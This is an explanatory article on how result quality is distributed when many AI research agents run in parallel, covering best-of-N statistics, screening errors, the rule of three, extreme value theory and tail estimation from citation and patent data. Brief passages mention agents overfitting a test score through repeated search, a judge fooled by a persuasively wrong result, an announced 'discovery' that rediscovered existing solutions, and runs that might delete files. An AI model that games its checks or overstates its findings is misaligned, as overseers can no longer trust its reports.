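# How the quality of results is distributed when many automated research attempts run in parallel

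## What does it mean to run many automated research attempts at once?

In parallel automated research, AI systems make many attempts at research problems at the same time. These systems are research agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because an agent is software, anyone with enough computing power can start a thousand copies about as easily as one. For example, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 mathematical problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts from it in October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

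We can judge a batch of that size by how good the best result is, how good a typical one is, how many are wrong or useless, and how likely it is that at least one run did some damage. Adding more attempts moves these measures in different directions.

### One attempt, and how to multiply it

An attempt is one complete run of an AI research system on one problem, from the prompt to the final output. The steps in between can be loosely specified. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave off-the-shelf coding agents a topic description, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Before the agents wrote up a result, the procedure called for a review by a fresh agent and, where possible, a check by proof or computation.

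Other systems split the work more formally. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computational research in which an ideation agent first writes a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a list of criteria the work must meet. An execution agent then writes variants of a program, runs them against an evaluation program and revises them within a fixed budget. A new variant replaces the best program so far only if it is correct and scores strictly higher. Later stages run control experiments and write a paper, and a separate agent checks the paper's numbers against the data. Any of these steps can go wrong. The hypothesis may be dull, the code may have a bug, or the conclusion may be stronger than its evidence. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so two attempts from the same prompt can diverge early and produce very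 different results.

One way to run many attempts is to direct them all at one problem, where a single success is enough. Inventors did this long before computers. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) mentions the 1,600 materials that Thomas Edison reportedly tested for lamp filaments, and the 81 compounds that DuPont synthesised in the search that led to nylon.

Another approach is to try each of many problems once. Extra attempts then go to new problems, so a solvable problem stays unsolved if its only run is unlucky. OpenAI's release seems to be close to this design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. However, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

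Agents can also share what they find. In Lange and colleagues' system, each parallel worker starts a cycle by reading the other workers' conclusions and ends it by publishing its own. At the end, the system merges the histories and picks the best correct program from any worker. In Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount it, one model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts). Sharing can keep agents from repeating each other's failed approaches, but it can also spread one agent's mistake to all the rest. It also makes attempts harder to count, because later work starts from a better position than earlier work and the runs are no longer independent. Viewed from outside, sixty cooperating agents that produce one proof have made one attempt.

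### Three distributions

When many automated attempts tackle the same problem under the same conditions, without sharing information, their results vary in quality. The *single-attempt distribution* is the spread of quality before any selection. The *best of N* is the highest-quality result among N attempts, and it has its own distribution because it varies from one batch of N to the next. The *released set* consists of the results that pass some screening and reach other people.

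A toy example shows how differently these behave. Suppose that ten attempts deserve marks of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, for an average of 3. Suppose also that the budget covered only N of the ten, chosen at random, and average over all the ways of choosing them. For the released set, compare two screens. The first is an accurate examiner who releases every attempt with a mark of 5 or more. The second is a judge who releases only one favourite and ranks the attempts correctly, except that one of the two attempts worth 1 is so persuasively wrong that the judge puts it above all the others.

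| Attempts (N) | Average attempt | Best of N | Accurate pass mark: number released | Accurate pass mark: average quality of releases | Judge with one blind spot: quality of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

Running more attempts doesn't improve the average attempt, because each one is drawn from the same distribution. The best of N does improve, from 3 to 8. With the accurate pass mark, more results are released, but their average quality stays the same. With the flawed judge, the released result first improves and then gets much worse, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the one attempt that the judge wrongly favours. The drop is this severe only because I gave the judge no safeguard against that attempt, but more generally,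 the gap between the best result in a batch and the result somebody picks from it can widen as N grows.

A screen that makes ordinary mistakes has a less dramatic effect. Suppose two in ten attempts produce good results, and the screen passes all the good results and a quarter of the bad ones. Ten attempts then yield four releases on average, two of them bad, and a hundred attempts yield forty, twenty of them bad. The share of accepted results that are good, which statisticians call *precision*, is one half in each case, but the number of bad results released grows tenfold. A reader who sees only the forty releases cannot work out how often the system succeeds without the *denominator*, the number of attempts including the failures.

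### What makes a result good, and who decides

Research quality has several parts that a single mark out of ten can't show separately. A result should be correct, new, and important, and it should answer the intended question. There are real cases of results that fail each of these criteria while meeting others.

An automated research attempt can produce a correct answer that isn't new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact located solutions that already existed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

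An automated research attempt may answer a related question instead of the intended one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that the construction covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the versions without one. Independent review of the proof was incomplete when they wrote. Anthropic's run on the Riemann hypothesis also missed its target, as Anthropic acknowledged in its report. The hypothesis is that all of a certain infinite family of points lie on one line. The model did not prove this, but it raised the share proven to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%, which is a substantial result on a related question.

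Importance is the hardest part to measure, and expert opinion is almost the only evidence for it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the OpenAI manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A *verifier* is whatever decides whether a result counts as good. The strictest kind is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions, barring a fault in the checker. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, and a Lean proof cannot establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Translating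 a proof into Lean can also be a huge job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes an 18-page proof about an Erdős problem that became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem.

In computational research, the verifier is often a test program that runs the candidate and returns a score. A test is easy to repeat, but a search that runs it many times can end up with a candidate that does well on the test but little else. Lange and colleagues guard against this by checking that the search and final evaluations are independent and use separate data. Another language model can also act as the verifier, reading a proof or a paper as a referee would. It can assess things that no test covers, but its verdicts are less certain.

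Human experts still verify much of the rest. After running a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts can weigh all four parts of quality, but they are slow and make mistakes too.

### The chance of at least one

Many questions about batches concern an event that either happens in an attempt or does not: the agent solves the problem, say, or deletes somebody's files. Let *p* be the chance of the event in one attempt. The chance that it does not happen is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it happens in none of N attempts is that number multiplied by itself N times, (1 − *p*)^N. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

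P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one event, a hundred give 63%, three hundred give 95%, and a thousand make it almost certain. While N is much smaller than 1/*p*, the chance is close to N times *p*, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. As N grows further, the chance levels off because it cannot exceed one. The same formula applies to breakthroughs and accidents, which is the basic reason running more attempts brings more of both.

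If the attempts are at different problems, each has its own *p*, and the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. Whether the attempts are independent matters more than whether they share the same *p*. In the extreme case where every attempt repeats the same reasoning, a thousand attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is still *p*.

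The formula also works backwards, when someone has watched n attempts and seen no event at all. Zero events do not mean zero risk. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set the chance of such a record to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on an event's probability at about 3/n after n independent trials without the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues took the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. They advise it for n above 30, although even at n = 20 it gives 15%, when the exact limit is 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations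 in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the data could not rule out a rate of 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100.

The limit is a worst case compatible with the data, and the true rate may be far lower. But after a thousand clean test runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate the next thousand runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one event. This calculation assumes the later runs take place under the same conditions as the tests.

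### Nelson's fighter aircraft

During the Cold War, economists studied how many research attempts to run at once. Richard Nelson worked on the question at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he asked how many competing projects a developer should fund. He found the case for parallel work clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. His better-known 1961 paper, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development*, illustrates the point with a fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer retells.

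Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, in which case it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The chance of a good design is 40%, so with one prototype the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two prototypes built in parallel, the chance of at least one good design is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third prototype raises the chance to 78%, a smaller gain than the second brought, and increases the expected cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three is still the best number.

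Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype, not with several built one after another. A developer who builds and tests one prototype at a time, stopping at the first satisfactory one or after three, can expect to spend $80.4 million and wait 65.7 months. On these numbers, all of the parallel plans cost more, but running attempts at once saves time.

Nelson's example is simpler than automated research in two respects. His test flights distinguish good designs from poor ones without error, and all good designs are equally valuable, so finding a second adds nothing. Research results vary much more in value, and a later attempt can be worth many times the best one so far.

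## How much better does the best result get as attempts multiply?

When results differ in value, the best of N attempts can keep improving long after the first success. How fast it improves depends on how much better the rare, exceptional attempts are than the ordinary ones. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws, describes this rate. Its simplest version assumes that attempts are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that someone can identify the best one without error.

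### How often a new attempt beats the old best

Suppose 99 attempts are complete and you run one more. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best, so the newest has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best. In general, the Nth attempt sets a new record with probability 1/N, whatever the distribution of quality, as long as there are no ties. Counting the first attempt as a record, a batch of 100 therefore produces 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 records on average, or about 5.2. A batch of 10,000 produces about 9.8, so the last 9,900 attempts add fewer than five records on average.

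In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones proves a closely related theorem. If F(x) is the chance that a single attempt scores above x, and Z is the best score from N attempts, then the distribution of N × F(Z) approaches an exponential distribution with an average of 1 as N grows. So after N attempts, the chance that the next one beats the current best is about 1/N, though it varies with how lucky the current best was. The theorem assumes little more than a continuous distribution of scores.

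The best result of N attempts is roughly the level x that a single attempt exceeds with probability 1/N, so solving for x is a quick way to find how the best result grows with N. Records are equally frequent for every distribution, but how much each one improves on the last depends on the distribution.

### Three growth laws

The result of a single attempt might follow a normal, exponential or power-law distribution. The *normal* distribution is the bell curve, whose upper tail thins out very quickly. In an *exponential* distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls by the same factor each time x increases by one unit. In a *power law*, the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), where α is the tail index. With α = 2, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter, however large x already is.

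Setting each of these chances equal to 1/N gives:

Normal: e^(−x²/2) ≈ 1/N, so x ≈ √(2 ln N)

Exponential: e^(−x) = 1/N, so x = ln N

Power law: x^(−α) = 1/N, so x = N^(1/α)

The expected best differs a little from these levels. The table gives its value for each distribution, in the units natural to that distribution.

| Attempts (N) | Normal: standard deviations above the average | Exponential: multiples of the average | Power law, α = 2: multiples of the minimum |
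|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

The exponential column matches the record counts because an exponential attempt that beats the current best does so by one unit on average, no matter how high the best already is. The expected best is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is close to ln N + 0.58. For the power law with α = 2, a record-setting attempt is on average twice as good as the old record, and the expected best is close to 1.77 × √N.

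If results are normally distributed, the average margin by which a new record beats the old one shrinks as the record rises. An attempt that beats a record of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean exceeds it by 0.32 standard deviations on average, and one that beats a record of 3.85 exceeds it by 0.23. The formula √(2 ln N) approximates how the expected best of N attempts grows with N, but it overestimates the values. It gives 3.0 standard deviations at N = 100 and 4.3 at N = 10,000, while numerical integration gives 2.5 and 3.9.

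Doubling the figure for N = 100 takes 400 attempts in total under the power law, about 18,000 under the exponential, and about two million under the normal. The same hundredfold increase in computing can therefore be a very good or a very poor investment, and you can't tell which from the average attempt. Whether research quality has a heavy tail is an empirical question.

### The three limiting families

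A classic result is that if the distribution of the best of N attempts, shifted and rescaled as N grows, settles into a stable shape, that shape belongs to one of three families.

The *Gumbel* family covers tails that thin out faster than any power law, including those of the normal and exponential distributions. With these tails, the best result in a large batch is fairly predictable. If quality is normally distributed and each batch has 10,000 attempts, the best result is between 3.4 and 4.4 standard deviations above the average in nine batches out of ten.

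The *Fréchet* family covers power-law tails, where luck has a much larger effect on the best result. With α = 2 and 10,000 attempts, the best result in the middle 90% of batches ranges from 58 to 442 times the minimum, with a median of 120. Two laboratories with identical systems and budgets could easily report best results that differ by a factor of three. The mean of 177 is well above the median because a few batches produce enormous results.

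The *Weibull* family covers many distributions with a hard ceiling, such as a score that cannot exceed 100%. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected best is 99.0 after 100 attempts and 99.99 after 10,000, so further attempts soon add almost nothing. Despite the name, the ordinary Weibull distribution, which Jones also uses, has no ceiling, and its maximum belongs to the Gumbel family.

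The best result can improve quickly with more attempts even when the distribution of quality belongs to the Gumbel family. Jones points out that this family includes the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality is normally distributed. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the median best result rises from about 12 times the typical attempt at N = 100 to about 45 times at N = 10,000. Over the batch sizes anyone is likely to run, a lognormal can look a lot like a power law.

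The families also differ in how much of a batch's total value comes from its top result, measured here as the expected best divided by the expected total. For evenly spread scores with a ceiling, the top result's share is about 2% at N = 100 and 0.02% at N = 10,000. A normal distribution with a mean three standard deviations above zero gives nearly the same shares. The exponential gives 5.2% and 0.1%, and the power law with α = 2 gives 8.9% and 0.9%.

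In all these cases the best result's share of the total value shrinks as the batch grows, so even a fairly heavy tail leaves most of the value outside the top result. When α is below 1, however, the total averages only 1/(1 − α) times the best result, no matter how large the batch is. At α = 0.5, for example, the whole batch is worth on average just twice its best result.

### When spread beats average

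Developers can improve the expected best result by running more attempts, raising the average quality of an attempt, or increasing the spread in quality. If quality is normally distributed, the expected best is the average plus the standard deviation times the figure in the table. Adding one point to the standard deviation therefore doesn't change the expected result of a single attempt, but it raises the expected best of 100 attempts by 2.5 points and the expected best of 10,000 by 3.9 points. With four attempts the increase is 1.03 points, slightly more than the increase from adding one point to the average.

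A steady system might have an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and an erratic one an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. On a single attempt, the steady system is ten points better on average. With ten attempts each, its expected best is 65, against 63 for the erratic system. Their expected bests are equal at about 28 attempts. With 100 attempts, the erratic system's is higher, at 78 against 75, and with 10,000 it is 98 against 89. Someone who compared the systems on one run each would pick the wrong one for a large search.

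The effect is even stronger with power laws. At α = 3, the expected best of 10,000 attempts is 29 times the minimum quality. Doubling the quality of every attempt would raise that to 58 times the original minimum, while lowering α to 2 and keeping the minimum the same would raise it to 177 times.

Spread in the upper tail improves the best result. Worse failures also increase variance, but they do not make the best result any better. Research on patents shows why variance alone can mislead. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) summarises findings by Singh and Fleming, who measured the quality of patents by their citations. Patents by lone inventors varied more in quality than patents by collaborators, but collaboration produced more very good patents and fewer bad ones.

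Girotra and colleagues ran an experiment to see what determines the quality of a group's best ideas. They asked 44 students, in groups of four, to invent products for the student market. Every student took part in both a team arrangement, in which the four worked together for 30 minutes, and a hybrid one, in which each worked alone for 10 minutes before the group met for 20. A separate panel of 41 business students then rated the 443 ideas for business value on a scale from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea.

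Hybrid groups produced an average of 28.5 ideas, compared with 11.8 for teams. The average hybrid idea scored only 0.27 points higher than the average team idea, but the five best hybrid ideas scored 0.85 points higher than the teams' five best (6.03 against 5.18). The researchers found no clear difference in variance, so the hybrid groups' best ideas probably scored higher mostly because those groups produced more ideas.

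The size of the gap is about what extreme value theory predicts. If quality is normally distributed, the five best of 28 ideas average about half a standard deviation higher than the five best of 12. The thirteen sample ideas printed in the paper have a standard deviation of about one point. Adding half a point to the difference in overall averages gives a predicted gap of about 0.8. Thirteen ideas are too few for a reliable estimate, but the agreement gives the theory some support.

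### How many attempts to buy

In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, Dahan and Mendelson (2001) ask how many design concepts a product developer should test in parallel to find the most profitable one, when every test costs money. Suppose profits follow a Gumbel distribution with scale b, a measure of their spread, and each test costs c. The expected profit of the best of n concepts then grows as b × ln n, so one more test adds about b/n. Further testing is worthwhile until that gain falls to c, at n = b/c.

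If b is $1 million and a test costs $10,000, the developer should run 100 tests. If the cost of a test halves, the best number doubles to 200, and the total budget stays at $1 million. For a Fréchet distribution, the solution, which de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, restate, is

n = [(b / cα) × Γ(1 − 1/α)]^(α/(α − 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With α = 2 and the same b and c, the best number of tests is about 7,850. Halving the cost now quadruples the number of tests and doubles the budget. In this model, then, cheaper attempts justify a larger total budget when the tail is heavy, but not when profits follow a Gumbel distribution.

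De Treville and colleagues applied the same theory to a European venture capital firm. Over 11 years the firm received 3,631 proposals, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. It turned down 66 proposals that looked interesting because nobody had time to evaluate them. If deal values have a power-law tail, multiplying the number of evaluations by k multiplies the expected value of the top deals by k^(1/α).

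The researchers had no direct measure of the tail of deal values, so they estimated it from the returns on stock market flotations. This gave an α of about 2.5, which they express as its reciprocal, 0.4. Evaluating 9% more deals would then raise the value of the best 35 by about 3.5%. On an average venture portfolio of $151 million, that is roughly $5 million, more than enough to pay for the extra capacity. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that flotation returns and deal values have similar tails.

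### Searching for ideas across a whole economy

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain long-run growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) seeks to explain why US research employment grew sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In its model, researchers sample possible production techniques from a probability distribution, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

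The record rule explains how a growing number of researchers can produce the same number of patents each year. If only improvements on the best technique earn a patent, the chance that a new draw earns one is about 1 divided by the number of draws so far. When the total number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of patents per year stays constant.

Productivity growth depends on the tail of the distribution from which new techniques are drawn. In Jones's restatement of Kortum's result, if the number of draws grows at rate g and the tail is a power law with exponent α, the best technique improves at rate g/α. With draws growing at 4% a year and α = 2, productivity grows at 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws adds a constant amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Kortum's model therefore needs a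 power law to produce a constant percentage growth rate, an assumption Jones finds uncomfortable.

He argues that productivity can grow steadily without a power law, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones and the number of combinations grows fast enough to make up for a thin tail. If each of m ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^m recipes. With an exponential tail, the best of 2^m draws grows as ln(2^m), which is about 0.69 × m. The best recipe thus improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if researchers expand the list of ingredients by 3% a year, productivity also grows by 3% a year. With a normal tail, productivity grows at half that rate.

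In the power-law model, each record is a large proportional improvement, so a constant flow of records can sustain growth. In the thin-tailed model, records are small improvements, and steady growth needs more of them every year. Kortum had evidence of a constant flow in the patents granted to US inventors, which numbered around 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones, with later data, finds that the United States granted 390,000 patents to inventors of all origins in 2019, and that annual academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970.

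He cautiously concludes that the evidence fits the combinatorial model better. Legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patent. A separate measure of breakthrough patents, based on their text, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns the number of new ideas rather than their value.

Nobody can evaluate all 2^m recipes when m is large. Each added ingredient doubles the number of combinations, so ten thousand attempts can cover every combination of only thirteen ingredients. Jones argues that most combinations need no serious evaluation. He repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most of them are like chicken ice cream, and notes that chess grandmasters find good moves without working through every line of play.

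If research agents can do the same, much of the search will happen within each attempt, as the agent rejects weak ideas before pursuing one. This would improve the distribution of results from a single attempt without increasing N. Adding copies of an agent does not alone produce combinatorial growth. Under an exponential tail, doubling the number of copies raises the expected quality of the best result by about 0.69 times the quality of an average attempt, however many copies were already running.

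### What the growth laws take for granted

Every formula above assumes that attempts are independent draws. Jones notes that the theory can still hold with some correlation if it fades quickly enough for blocks of neighbouring draws to behave like independent ones. That condition may not hold for parallel runs of one model. Because they share the same training, two attempts can repeat an idea however far apart they are in the batch, and 10,000 correlated attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. In Girotra and colleagues' experiment, team ideas resembled the idea just before them more often than hybrid ideas did, and this resemblance did not make them better.

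The growth laws also require every attempt to come from the same distribution. If a laboratory starts with its most promising problems, later attempts will have worse prospects, and the best result will level off sooner than the formulas predict. If agents learn from earlier runs, the distribution may improve instead. Even when the distribution stays fixed, 100 attempts provide very little information about results that occur once in 10,000, so extending the curve to 10,000 attempts means guessing the shape of the tail.

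The remaining assumption is that somebody can recognise the best result. De Treville and colleagues report that their growth rule holds even when investors judge deals imperfectly, plausibly because a deal worth many times the others is hard to miss. Where the differences are smaller, poor selection can lose most of the gain. Girotra and colleagues asked each group to choose its own five best ideas, and the groups' rankings correlated at less than 0.2 with those of independent judges. The five ideas that hybrid groups chose had an average business value of 4.63, compared with 6.03 for the five best they had produced and 4.79 for all their ideas.

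## How heavy is the tail of research quality, and how is it measured?

Extra attempts improve the best result much more when the tail of research quality is heavy than when it is thin, so anyone planning a large batch needs to know which kind of tail research results have. In human research, people have measured paper counts, citations and patent values for about a century. These measures are extremely unequal, but it remains unclear whether their tails follow a power law or a lognormal, both of which are heavy. The lognormal tail eventually thins out faster, which makes little difference to the best of a hundred results but a great deal to the best of a million.

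### Papers per scientist

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted how many papers each of 6,891 chemists had in the index *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. The number of chemists with n papers fell roughly as 1/n². Under that rule, for every 100 chemists with one paper, there are 25 with two and one with ten. The exact exponent was 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for a smaller group of physicists.

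These exponents describe the share of authors with exactly n papers, while the tail index describes the share with at least n. The tail index is lower by one, because adding up 1/k² for every k from n upwards gives roughly 1/n. Many papers call the higher number α, so readers have to subtract one before comparing it with a tail index.

Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the chemists' data by maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, and got a result equivalent to a tail index of 0.97. Taken literally, an index below 1 means that the average number of papers per chemist is infinite, which is impossible for people with finite careers. A power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff, e^(−0.0173n), where n is the number of papers, fitted much better. The cutoff barely changes the predicted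 number of chemists with five papers but reduces the number with a hundred by more than 80%.

Even so, a curve that fits better overall may not fit the most prolific authors better. The most prolific chemist had 346 papers. The pure power law implies about 15 chemists with that many or more, and the version with a cutoff implies about 0.01. The thousands of authors with one or two papers influence the fit far more than the few at the top.

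### Shockley's product of abilities

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, and he offered an explanation for this inequality. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's data, where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

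To publish, a researcher must find a problem, make progress on it, recognise a result, write it up and get it past referees. Shockley proposed that output depends on the product of these abilities, so small advantages multiply. *Leaky Pipelines*, a note on such processes, repeats his example of eight factors, in which someone who is 50% better at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much.

A product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. If there are eight factors and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √8 × 0.5, or 1.41. A researcher at the 99th percentile then produces 27 times as much as the median researcher.

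The same argument could apply to a single automated attempt, since a failure at any stage, from the hypothesis to the paper, can ruin the rest. If the quality of the result is the product of how well each stage goes, it should be roughly lognormal. But Shockley's factors are abilities that vary from person to person, and copies of one model start with the same abilities. Their results differ only because of the problems they work on and luck within each run, so the spread may well be narrower than among human researchers.

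A wide lognormal can also look like a power law, as Montroll and Shlesinger (1982) showed in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* by building on Shockley's model. If the logarithm of quality has a standard deviation of 1.5, the tail falls as fast as a power law with an index of 1.8 near the top 1% of results and 2.6 near the top 0.01%. Someone with data for only part of that range could easily mistake the gentle curve on a log-log plot for a straight line.

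There is also a mechanism that produces a true power law. It is called cumulative advantage, and it means that success makes further success more likely. For example, a paper with many citations attracts readers, some of whom cite it again. Price developed the theory in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. One limiting case is an inverse square law like Lotka's.

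If this feedback drives the tail of citations, the tail reflects readers' behavior more than the quality of papers, and independent attempts by an AI system would not have such a tail until people started reading the results. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley) links each of four types of distribution to a different mechanism, then tests the distributions against one another to see which mechanisms the data can rule out.

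### Citations and patents

Counts of papers per person measure careers, so citations and patent values are closer to the quality of a single result. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, analysed the citations that 415,229 papers from 1981 had received by June 1997. The average was 16 and the maximum was 8,904. A power law with a tail index of 2.16 plausibly fitted the 0.8% of papers with at least 160 citations. It implies a maximum of around 7,000, reasonably close to the real one. But a lognormal fitted the same papers just as well.

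Earlier researchers obtained tail indices of 1.5 and 1.9 from the same citation data, using less reliable methods. Such differences matter for planning because a hundredfold increase in attempts multiplies the best result by about 22 if the tail index is 1.5 and by about 8 if it is 2.16.

*Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) studied German patents that were applied for in 1977 and ran to full term, using the patent holders' own estimates of their value. The most valuable patents accounted for a large fraction of the total value. A lognormal distribution fitted better than either a power law or the more flexible, three-parameter Singh-Maddala distribution.

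Silverberg and Verspagen, in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, reached a more mixed conclusion from patent citations and owners' valuations. Their distributions looked lognormal overall, but the tails were fatter than a lognormal's. The two studies can both be right about their data, because a fit to a whole distribution mostly reflects ordinary patents, which a fit to the tail ignores.

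| Quantity | Fit starts at | Tail index | Rival distributions | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per chemist | 1 paper | 0.97 | Power law with cutoff fits better | Smolinsky |
| Papers per mathematician | 133 papers | 3.3 | Lognormal fits equally well | Clauset and colleagues |
| Citations per paper | 160 citations | 2.16 | Lognormal fits equally well | Clauset and colleagues |
| Value of German patents | Full-term patents | None | Lognormal fits best | Harhoff and colleagues |

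The chemists' and mathematicians' indices probably differ largely because the fits start at different points. The chemists' fit covers everyone with at least one paper, while the mathematicians' covers only the most prolific 0.25%. A lognormal distribution would produce an index that rises further out in the tail, but the two groups also differ in field and period, and the mathematicians' counts include joint papers.

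Citations and prices are imperfect measures of research quality. Wrong papers can be cited by their critics, and a deep result in a small field may have few readers. A patent's price reflects what its owner can earn from it, not the benefits to everyone else, and a theorem has no price. Both measures also omit research that was never published or patented, so the distribution of quality across all human research attempts could be quite different from what these data show.

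### Why a straight line proves little

The usual first step in examining a tail is to draw a *survival plot*, which shows the share of results that are at least x for each value x, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power law appears as a straight line because the logarithm of x^(−α) is −α × ln x, and the steepness of the line is the tail index α.

Other distributions look straight too. When Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all three looked roughly straight. Fitting a line by eye or by ordinary regression can also give the wrong slope. On 10,000 artificial values with a true tail index of 1.5, regressions on histograms gave indices between 0.2 and 0.5, with misleadingly small error estimates. Regressions on the survival curve came much closer.

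A high R², the share of the variation that a regression line accounts for, does not make the method reliable, because data from other distributions can also produce a high R². Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) trace the practice back to Lotka, who fitted his line after leaving out the most prolific authors. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) still follows it, fitting a power law to papers ranked by citations and treating an R² close to 1 as evidence of a good fit. The exponent of a ranking is the reciprocal of the tail index, so a higher exponent in that paper means a heavier tail.

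### The Hill estimator

The *Hill estimator* is the maximum likelihood estimate of a power law's tail index. Suppose ten attempts produce results worth 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 20 and 40 thousand dollars, and the tail might be a power law above a threshold of 10 thousand. The method divides each result above the threshold by the threshold and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio.

| Result above 10 | Result ÷ 10 | Natural logarithm |
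|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.262 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 1.386 |

The logarithms average 0.569, and the tail index is the reciprocal of that average:

α = k / Σ ln(xᵢ / u) = 5 / 2.843 ≈ 1.76

Here u is the threshold and k is the number of results above it. The formula works because, in a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α.

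The standard error is roughly α/√k, or 0.79, so the true index could easily be 1 or 3. Without the result worth 40, the estimate would be 2.7, which would imply a fairly mild tail. With all ten results and a threshold of 5, it would be 0.94, which would imply an infinite average.

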